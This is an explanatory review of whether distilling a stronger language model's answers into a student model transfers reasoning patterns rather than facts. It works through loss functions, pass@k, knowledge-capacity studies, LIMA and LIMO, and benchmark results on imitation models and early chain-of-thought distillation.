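# Distilling Reasoning Patterns Rather Than Facts from a Stronger Model's Answers

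## What it means to train a model on another model's answers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, the teacher is usually larger and stronger. Developers have it answer thousands of questions and train the student on the answers, and the student often scores higher afterwards on tests of mathematics, programming and science. A common explanation is that the student learns ways of reasoning from the answers but few facts. On this account, the student had already seen the facts in the web text used for its initial training, where people seldom write out their reasoning in full.

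Training one model on another's answers predates chatbots. *KDFP* (2026) credits Bucilua and colleagues with introducing the technique in 2006, when they trained small classifiers on synthetic data generated by larger models. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues instead trained the student model to match the teacher's probabilities. Researchers still use both methods with language models.

### From web text to a teacher's answers

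A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers pass trillions of tokens through the model and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Much of the training text comes from the web. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained small models on a fairly typical mix of filtered web pages, Wikipedia, academic papers, Stack Exchange threads, mathematics and examples of instruction-following.

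Supervised fine-tuning carries on from there with a much smaller set of examples, each a question x and an answer y. In distillation the teacher wrote y. The student as it stood before this step is the base model. Training drives down a quantity called the loss, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write in its standard form as a sum over the tokens of the answer:

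L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the t-th token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the tokens before it in the answer. A token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining minimises the same quantity on ordinary text, so the two stages differ mainly in the text they use.

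This loss rewards the student only for giving a high probability to the exact tokens the teacher wrote. It does not depend on whether the answer is true, or on whether a token belongs to a date or to a remark that the last step looks wrong. A token's weight depends on how improbable the student found it. Yu and colleagues compare the standard loss with a simpler one that adds up −p, where p is the probability the student gives each token, and show that the logarithm multiplies each token's effect on the parameters by 1/p. A token at probability 0.01 therefore has a hundred times the effect it would have under the simpler loss, while a token at 0.99 has about the same small effect under both. If the base model already completes a sentence about the boiling point of water correctly and with confidence, training on that sentence changes little. But a fact the student does not know produces a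 large loss, just as an unfamiliar step of reasoning does. The formula does not favour reasoning over facts, so any tilt towards reasoning has to be explained by the training text or by what the student could already predict.

### Reasoning traces and rejection sampling

A teacher model can give only an answer, or it can first write out the intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes response distillation, which uses answers alone, from reasoning distillation, which adds the steps. Traces vary widely in length. Yu and colleagues built three sets of training answers to mathematics problems. Answers averaged 426 tokens in the simplest set, 1,337 in the middle one and 9,062 in the most complex, which the teacher (the small open model Qwen3-4B) wrote in its "thinking"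 mode. The final result takes up only a handful of the tokens in a 9,000-token answer, so almost all of the loss comes from the trace.

Most developers filter the traces before training. In this procedure, called rejection sampling, the teacher answers each question several times, and developers keep only the traces whose final answer matches the known correct one. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe it as the standard first stage, with fine-tuning as the second. The filter can discard more than half of the answers. When Yu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 3,000 competition-style problems, 25,778 of the 48,000 were incorrect. The filter also removes the hardest questions. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, found that the teacher Qwen3-32B failed in all 64 attempts on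 about 13% of the problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. A student trained only on correct traces would learn nothing from those problems.

In this basic form, the filter checks only the final answer. It keeps a trace that reaches the right number through a false step, and discards a sound derivation that ends in the wrong number because of one arithmetic slip. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, which is one reason so much research on distillation uses mathematics and code. Solving problems in these subjects takes comparatively few stored facts, so the results may not carry over to medicine or history.

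### Written answers and full probabilities

Suppose the teacher has just written "Let me". It may give the token "check" a probability of 0.6 and "try" 0.3, with the rest spread over its vocabulary. The written answer shows only the token it drew, say "check". A student trained on the full probabilities would also learn that "try" was a serious alternative. The loss then has a second sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probability q:

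L = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains how the two kinds of training connect. When only the text is available, q puts all its weight on the token the teacher wrote, the inner sum shrinks to one term, and the training becomes ordinary fine-tuning. Kajitsuka and colleagues accordingly treat training on written answers as a sampling approximation of training on the full probabilities, because many answers to the same question would gradually reveal those probabilities. Methods that use the full probabilities also differ from one another in how they measure the distance between teacher and student (forward or reverse KL) and in whether the student writes the text that the teacher scores (on-policy distillation).

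With closed commercial models, developers can usually get only the text. *SODA* (2026) calls this "the practical reality" for teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude. Companies that have returned token probabilities have returned few of them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), for example, describes an option that listed at most the five most likely tokens at each position. The text may also omit the full reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for the GPT-5.5 generation, the company does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request. This is a problem for developers who want to transfer reasoning, because the student may never receive the text that is supposed to contain it.

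Even with open models, comparing probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that different model families generally split it differently.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 20, its pass@1 on that problem is 5%. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or just under 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows that, in general, a problem with success probability p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers estimate pass@k from a larger pool of answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws 256 answers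 per problem and computes the chance that a random k of them include a correct one.

The gap between the two measures can be wide. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), one base model solved 18.41% of a set of test problems on a single attempt and 80.37% within 64 attempts. Such a model can already produce correct solutions to most of the problems, but it rarely does. If distillation raised its pass@1 to 50%, the student might have learned only to produce those solutions more often.

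*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied pass@k, previously a measure for programming tasks, to reasoning in general. Pass@k counts a problem as within a model's reach if any of k attempts succeeds, so a higher score after distillation suggests that the student model has gained something new. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports such a rise and credits distillation with "injecting reasoning-related knowledge into the model", which could mean either reasoning patterns or facts.

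A weakness of this reading is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck, so a high pass@k means much less on a multiple-choice test than on a proof. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives the example of a probability task with only 30 possible answers in its test set, on which a base model got a perfect score when given 8,192 attempts per problem.

### One answer, sentence by sentence

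How many grams of carbon dioxide form when 8 grams of methane burn completely? A teacher might answer as follows.

| | Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question gives grams but reactions go by number of molecules, so I will convert to moles first. | Reasoning move (plan) |
| 2 | Methane is CH₄, and it burns in oxygen to give carbon dioxide and water. | Fact |
| 3 | The balanced equation is CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O, so each mole of methane gives one mole of carbon dioxide. | Fact or computation |
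| 4 | The atomic masses are 12 for carbon, 1 for hydrogen and 16 for oxygen. | Fact |
| 5 | A mole of methane therefore weighs 16 grams and a mole of carbon dioxide 44 grams. | Computation or fact |
| 6 | Eight grams of methane is half a mole, which gives 0.5 × 44 = 22 grams of carbon dioxide. | Computation |
| 7 | Let me check the total: 8 grams of methane and 32 of oxygen go in, 22 of carbon dioxide and 18 of water come out, and both sides make 40. | Reasoning move (check), with a computation inside it |

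Sentences 3 and 5 are troublesome. A student model can work out the balanced equation by counting atoms or recall it from the many chemistry textbooks that include it, and the written sentence is the same either way. Sentence 7 serves as a reasoning step, though its content is arithmetic.

Researchers who label real traces have the same difficulty. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) defined eight sentence types and had the model GPT-4o assign one or more to each sentence. They used 20 traces on hard mathematics problems, written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, itself a distilled student. Of the sentences, 32.7% were computation, 20.1% fact retrieval, 15.5% planning, and 14.0% expressions of doubt or backtracking. Fact retrieval includes details restated from the question, so the share of sentences that recall facts the model had to have stored is lower than 20.1%. Ki, Duh and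 Carpuat (2026) reused the scheme in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* and found that human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, so the types are usable, but some sentences are still hard to label. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks where long traces go wrong, includes the borderline case of a single fact that could count as a new inference, a repetition of what the question gave, or a check that something holds.

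Papers draw the line between facts and reasoning in different places, and the choice affects what an experiment can show. Yu and colleagues count "the precise execution of intermediate computations" as factual knowledge, which would make sentence 6 factual. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, based on how much a model has to transform the information it starts from. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) has the strictest definition, in which each fact is a whole lookup table of random entries that no rule could produce. The atomic masses in sentence 4 come close to meeting it, since a student has either stored them or not. Defining factual knowledge this strictly, as associations that a model must store because it can't derive them, gives the clearest tests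 but leaves a good part of any ordinary answer unclassified.

### The claim in three parts

The common explanation of distillation runs together three statements.

1. The student gains reasoning patterns: reusable ways of proceeding, such as splitting a problem, checking a result or backtracking, whatever the subject.
2. The student gains little factual knowledge.
3. The reason is that its pretraining text already held the facts and seldom held the written-out reasoning.

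Yu and colleagues' "Behavioral Hypothesis" is the closest published version of the idea that distillation transfers reasoning patterns rather than facts. Under this hypothesis, distillation helps models organise what they already know into reusable reasoning patterns. But they do not assume that distillation transfers no knowledge at all.

Each part can be true without the others. A student trained on many chemistry answers might learn to check its totals and also memorise the atomic masses that recur in those answers, which would make the first part true and the second false. The reverse can also happen. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned students that had already had instruction training, and in most configurations the students scored lower on mathematics than before. Students whose scores fell may well have gained few facts, but they are unlikely to have learned useful new patterns of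 reasoning.

The third part is an explanation, and it can be wrong even if the first two are correct. The student may have gained few facts because a set of mathematics answers contains few, or because each appeared only once. The reasoning patterns may have been common enough in pretraining, and the base model may have sometimes used them, as a low pass@1 and a high pass@64 would suggest. Conversely, the third part could be right that web text is full of facts and short of written-out reasoning, even if distillation taught the student little beyond a format for its answers.

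## Theory: what web text already holds and what a teacher's answers add

The third part of the claim uses the student's pretraining to explain the first two. A distillation dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining text, so it can teach few facts that the student has not already seen many times. Web text seldom spells out reasoning step by step, but reasoning traces repeat the same few patterns, so a small dataset is enough to teach them. Each step of this explanation has some evidence. The weakest step is the assumption that the student knows any fact that appears somewhere in its pretraining text.

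### The size of the two datasets

Suppose developers fine-tune a student on 17,000 traces, a number researchers have used, with about 9,000 tokens in each, or roughly 150 million tokens in total. The small open model ZAYA1-8B was trained on 4 trillion tokens in its second pretraining phase alone, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). The traces come to about 0.004% of that.

This is only an order-of-magnitude illustration, because developers usually train on the traces several times and pretraining budgets differ widely. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 36 trillion tokens for its comparison models, which would put the share between 0.0004% and 0.008%.

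A token count also doesn't measure information. At 25 tokens per fact, 150 million tokens could state six million separate facts, so size alone doesn't rule out a large gain in factual knowledge. For that gain, the student would also have to retain facts that appeared only a handful of times.

### How models store facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can retain. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthday" and a date. They invented up to 20 million people, trained models from scratch only on their biographies, and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to predict the values as accurately as it did. They drew birth dates from 12 × 28 × 200 possibilities, so one date takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A university from a list of 300 takes about 8 bits. The city where someone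 works takes no extra bits once the model has learned where each employer is headquartered, because the employer determines the city.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models held about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of size and architecture. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass over a large corpus can include thousands of exposures to a famous fact and one to an obscure fact. After only 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000.

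The figure of 2 bits depends on the set-up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on other models and got about 0.8, though it treats its values as the amount stored, not the maximum possible. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

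Even at the generous figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a small model can store only a small fraction of its corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At that rate it could store about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens it read. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, then retained less about each sample and learned more of the patterns that samples share.

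If a date appears in one trace and the student goes through the dataset five times, it sees the date five times. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that it would hardly learn the date. But they trained models from scratch on millions of facts at once, and a pretrained student may need far fewer exposures to learn a few thousand.

### Why a procedure needs fewer examples

The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). If the coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 100, this rule covers nearly 100 million different questions. A student that learns the rule from a few hundred worked examples can answer all of them, but memorising a few hundred birthdays only lets it answer questions about those birthdays.

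The student also sees procedures more often than individual facts. If each of 17,000 traces includes a check of the result, one pass over the data gives the student 17,000 examples of checking, each in a different context, but only one example of a date that a single trace mentions. This repetition would tilt the student towards reasoning even if its pretraining text had been full of worked reasoning. It therefore supports the first two parts of the claim but offers an alternative explanation to the third. By the same reasoning, a student should be able to learn facts that recur across many traces, as atomic masses do in chemistry answers.

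*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) examines the same trade-off in pretraining. Traces train a model to combine steps, but they reinforce only the facts they contain, so the paper concludes that they are an inefficient way to teach facts.

### What the pretraining text contributes

All this assumes that models extract general procedures from text rather than just retrieving worked answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested that assumption in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a document had been given more weight in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

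The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for reasoning questions. For at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the answers to individual steps, but the documents containing them ranked low. Documents that ranked high for one slope question tended to rank high for others, while factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Many of these slope documents showed how to compute a slope in code or in a formula. When Ruis and colleagues tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, most of the correlation in rankings disappeared.

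This is good evidence that models learn procedures and facts differently, at least for simple mathematics. Ruis and colleagues tested only two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, all of which the models could already do reliably. They also searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus, so they may have missed rare documents that influence reasoning most. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so plainly relevant.

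The result casts some doubt on the third part of the claim, because web text evidently contains plenty of procedures and the models had learned them before any distillation. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as chance would predict among those that most influenced the models' reasoning. If web text lacks something, it is more likely to be deliberation, such as choosing a method, noticing that a result looks wrong and starting again, than a procedure like the formula for a slope.

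Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* that human writing is the compressed end product of a longer process of thought, which web text omits. To restore some of that process, they had GPT-4o-mini insert "latent thoughts" between passages of mathematical web pages, then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% when trained on the raw pages and 19.4% when trained on a step-by-step paraphrase of them.

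Some of this large gain may come from added facts rather than reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to supply missing background knowledge as well as the steps behind each claim. In one example, a web page tells readers to find the best new axis for their data, and the inserted passage adds the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors. The paraphrase result suggests that most of the gain does not come from new facts, since rewriting the pages step by step accounted for about 14 of the 20 points. Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write its own thoughts after a little initial supervision, and it kept improving for at least three rounds with no stronger model to supply new facts.

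### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Even if a teacher's answers contain new facts, the student may fail to learn them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question many times, with varied prompts and random sampling, and classed a fact as Unknown if the model never gave the right answer. About 36% of the facts were Unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on short questions and answers, varying the share of Unknown facts while keeping the number of examples fixed.

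The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Until then, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and its accuracy on other facts had fallen. A version trained only on Unknown facts answered 37.5% of the held-out questions correctly when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, and 25.8% at the end. On facts the original model had always got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, each Unknown example the model learned lowered held-out accuracy by about as much as each known example raised it.

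Gekhman and colleagues interpret the drop as hallucination, in which the model wrongly answers questions it could have answered correctly from its earlier knowledge. One possible mechanism is over-generalisation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which names a model had just learned as answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

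The speed matters most for distillation, because a student that goes through its traces only a few times will probably pick up few of the facts it lacked. However, 50 passes were enough to teach every Unknown fact, so fine-tuning can teach facts, and the second part of the claim doesn't hold in general. The experiment also used only bare questions and answers, whereas a trace usually surrounds a fact with related statements, which might make the fact easier to learn.

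Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave the highest held-out accuracy, 43.6%, ahead of both Unknown facts and facts it always got right (40.5%). Fine-tuning seems to have mainly helped the model recall knowledge it could already recall some of the time.

### LIMA, LIMO and the power of a few examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that fine-tuning draws on stored knowledge. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, and had people compare its responses with those of other systems. The raters judged LIMA's response as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues drew a general claim from these results, the Superficial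 Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that fine-tuning teaches the model which format to use.

Preference ratings are weak evidence for such a broad statement, because people may reward a well-presented answer regardless of what the model knows. LIMA's examples also came mostly from web forums and the researchers themselves, so it did not test distillation. The hypothesis also goes further than the claim about distillation. If capabilities as well as knowledge come from pretraining, a student gains neither facts nor reasoning patterns from its teacher, only a habit of using the ones it already has.

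Later work narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), training on 1,000 task-specific examples worked far better than training on 1,000 LIMA-style examples for school mathematics and questions that combine several facts. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that format and style level off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data. This is consistent with the student learning something about reasoning, not just how to lay out an answer.

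*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless made the less-is-more argument for reasoning. The team picked 817 problems from tens of millions, collected detailed solutions from people and from models including DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The model's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME. It also rose from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, although the training examples were all mathematics. Those examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much science. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the examples served as "cognitive templates" for using it.

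To check the role of pretraining, LIMO also trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one, but its pretraining text was poorer, especially in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0% on the AIME, so what a student gains from a few examples depends heavily on its pretraining. But the comparison can't show which part of the better pretraining mattered. More mathematical text means more theorems and also more worked solutions, and the newer model may have seen more reasoning.

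Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, counted bits instead of examples. They looked for the shortest program that would bring a pretrained model up to a given score. The program could contain a prompt, training data or parameter changes, all compressed. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. None of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6% on it unaided. By Allen-Zhu and Li's accounting, 4,358 bits would hold the details of fewer than 100 invented people, so the program can hardly have worked by adding facts.

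The last few points take far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with about 150 kilobytes, while the smaller SmolLM3 needed some 6 gigabytes to reach its best score on the same test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that there may be shorter programs they did not find. Still, their results reconcile much of the dispute, because a model can gain a lot from very little information early on and still need much more to keep improving.

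These studies support the idea that the model had the facts before fine-tuning, but they give much less support to the idea that it lacked the reasoning. If a few hundred examples are enough to elicit the reasoning, pretraining must have already taught most of it, and the base model just seldom used it. The third part of the claim is more plausible if it means that web text makes written-out reasoning improbable, rather than that web text leaves it out.

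### In the corpus, stored and recalled

Even if the pretraining corpus "already held the facts," a particular student can fail to use a given fact in several ways.

| State of the fact | What the student can do | What a teacher's answers could add |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the corpus (for example, a later event) | At best infer it from other facts | The fact |
| In the corpus but not stored | At best infer it from other facts | The fact, with more exposures |
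| Stored but not recalled | Complete the original passage, but fail on a plain question | A way of reaching it |
| Recalled | Answer the question directly | Little |

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these failures are, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text up to that point. It counted as known only if the model also answered four plain questions about it, two in each direction (for example, from the band to the club and from the club to the band).

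Larger models stored far more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of them, and the model with 27 billion failed to store 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98%. Pretraining text usually includes Wikipedia, so these facts were almost certainly in the corpus. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a very large student already has the facts, but on this test that assumption is false for a very small one. Students are often small, and the facts they lack are likely to be the ones the corpus repeats least.

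Even the strongest models failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts directly. When Calderon and colleagues let thinking models write out reasoning first, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions required no multi-step inference, so the reasoning seems to have helped the models find what they had stored.

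Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how that works in models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the meaningless phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of simple factual questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A larger part came from the trace's content. The model tended to recall related facts before answering, and giving it a short list of those facts recovered most of the benefit even with reasoning off. When a trace included false facts, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

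This makes factual benchmarks hard to interpret. A student that has learned to write long traces may score higher on a factual test without having learned any new facts. Pass@k doesn't solve this problem, because reasoning raised it too. For Qwen3-32B, it nearly doubled in some cases even though the model's stored knowledge stayed the same.

Training can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the open model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by just over one percentage point on two sets of trivia questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, so the model apparently did not use its best reasoning for factual questions by default. Reinforcement learning then improved models' recall of stored knowledge. A habit of recalling related facts to find an answer would count as a reasoning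 pattern, even though its effect shows up as factual accuracy.

### Pretraining text that already contains traces

Student models are also increasingly trained on reasoning traces, not just web pages, before fine-tuning. The developers of ZAYA1-8B included long reasoning traces in every pretraining phase. Such traces also made up 86.1% and 75.0% of its midtraining mixes, the text used between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. One midtraining stage used 1.2 trillion tokens, so the model saw roughly a trillion tokens of traces, about 6,000 times as many tokens as in the illustration with 17,000 examples. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a midtraining stage of 1,150 billion tokens, including 850 billion tokens of reasoning data. Models wrote about half of that. Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano, two other recent open models, also trained on reasoning traces or fine-tuning examples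 before the final stage.

Students like these have already seen plenty of written-out reasoning, so scarcity can't explain what they gain from more of it. This early exposure also doesn't seem interchangeable with later fine-tuning. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared models pretrained with and without reasoning data and then gave them the same later training. The developers of ZAYA1-8B cite it for the finding that reasoning data in pretraining can produce gains that fine-tuning does not recover. If that finding holds up, fine-tuning on a few hundred traces can draw out a good deal of reasoning ability, but it can't replace reasoning data in pretraining.

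*It's All Training* describes a 600-million-parameter model pretrained entirely on synthetic text, once with reasoning traces and once without. With traces, it scored 17.7% instead of 16.6% on a test of factual recall, and 24.3% instead of 22.0% on average over eight open-ended tasks. The small change in recall fits the idea that traces teach few facts. But this model learned both facts and reasoning from synthetic text, so the contrast between web text that supplies facts and a teacher that supplies reasoning does not apply to it.

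## Benchmark comparisons of models trained on a stronger model's answers

If distillation transfers reasoning patterns but few facts, a student model should improve on reasoning tests and score about the same on factual ones. Many of the scores published for both kinds of test since 2022 fit that prediction. But few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the teacher's answers, and a factual test can miss facts that the student has stored.

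### Students of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024, first posted in 2023) by training their own student models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations on many subjects that users had posted online.

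About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the same students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming problems, multiple-choice exam questions and factual knowledge (Natural Questions). Training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not raise these scores, but starting from a larger base model did.

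The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself got 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The middle row fits the second part of the claim, that students gain few facts. But the flat GSM8K scores count against the first part, because these students didn't get better at reasoning either. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that students improve only on tasks the training data covers heavily.

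Unless many of ChatGPT's questions happened to overlap with the test, most of the gain in the last row probably came from better recall of facts LLaMA had already stored, rather than from a transfer of new ones. The 6,000 answers can include only a small fraction of the facts such a test might cover. Gekhman and colleagues' results with half-known facts also support this explanation.

The drop in the middle row may also have little to do with stored facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between chatty training data and a test that requires a short, exact answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar drop in a different model, whose score on open-ended trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning. Its accuracy hardly changed when the questions were multiple choice, and the first token of the correct answer stayed near the top of its predictions.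 The model still had the facts but often failed to produce them, so a lower factual score after distillation is poor evidence that a student has forgotten facts.

### How style misled the raters

The students' answers looked increasingly like ChatGPT's as the training data grew. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

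In one example, ChatGPT and the student explain how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. Both answers open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the student's is wrong throughout. For instance, it describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A rater who doesn't know the subject would have to look this up, and few crowd workers have the time.

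Using a model as the judge did not solve the problem, because GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd's.

Gudibande and colleagues interpret their results much as Zhou and colleagues did in the LIMA study. They even suggest that developers avoid new facts in fine-tuning data, because a student trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to guess. Their evidence is strong for ordinary chat answers from 2023 but applies much less to reasoning traces, which show far more of the work behind an answer.

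### Step-by-step explanations, 2022–2023

Other groups had already begun to train student models on worked explanations, and they saw gains in reasoning. Those models were so weak by current standards that their absolute scores are only of historical interest, but the differences in their scores between tests are still informative.

Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on explanations from the much larger PaLM. The fine-tuned T5 solved 21.99% of GSM8K problems, compared with 8.11% for the same model fine-tuned on final answers alone. They also scored the student with an external calculator that redid each sum and carried the corrected result forward. This raised the student's score to 38.21%, but raised PaLM's only from 56.9% to 58.6%. So the student often set up a problem correctly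 but got the arithmetic wrong. It had learned to plan solutions better than it had learned to do the computations, and Yu and colleagues would count the computations as factual knowledge.

In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) tested small versions of GPT-3 as students on 12 sets of problems, with a 175-billion-parameter version as the teacher. The table shows results on four of these sets for the largest student, which has 6.7 billion parameters. MultiArith contains simple arithmetic word problems. CommonSenseQA and StrategyQA depend more on knowledge of the world. StrategyQA contains questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which takes two facts and a comparison to answer.

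| | MultiArith | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no fine-tuning | 5.00 | 2.35 | 19.98 | 51.09 |
| Student trained on answers alone | 15.00 | 6.14 | 76.17 | 65.21 |
| Student trained on explanations | 33.33 | 6.75 | 56.76 | 55.02 |
| Teacher | 78.89 | 40.26 | 61.75 | 53.57 |

Training on explanations more than doubled the student's MultiArith score compared with training on answers alone. With 64 different explanations of each problem, the student reached 53.33%. Since the extra explanations added no new problems, this suggests that seeing the same kind of solution in many forms helps. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that the structure of the teacher's text matters more than its specific content. The explanations hardly helped on the harder GSM8K problems.

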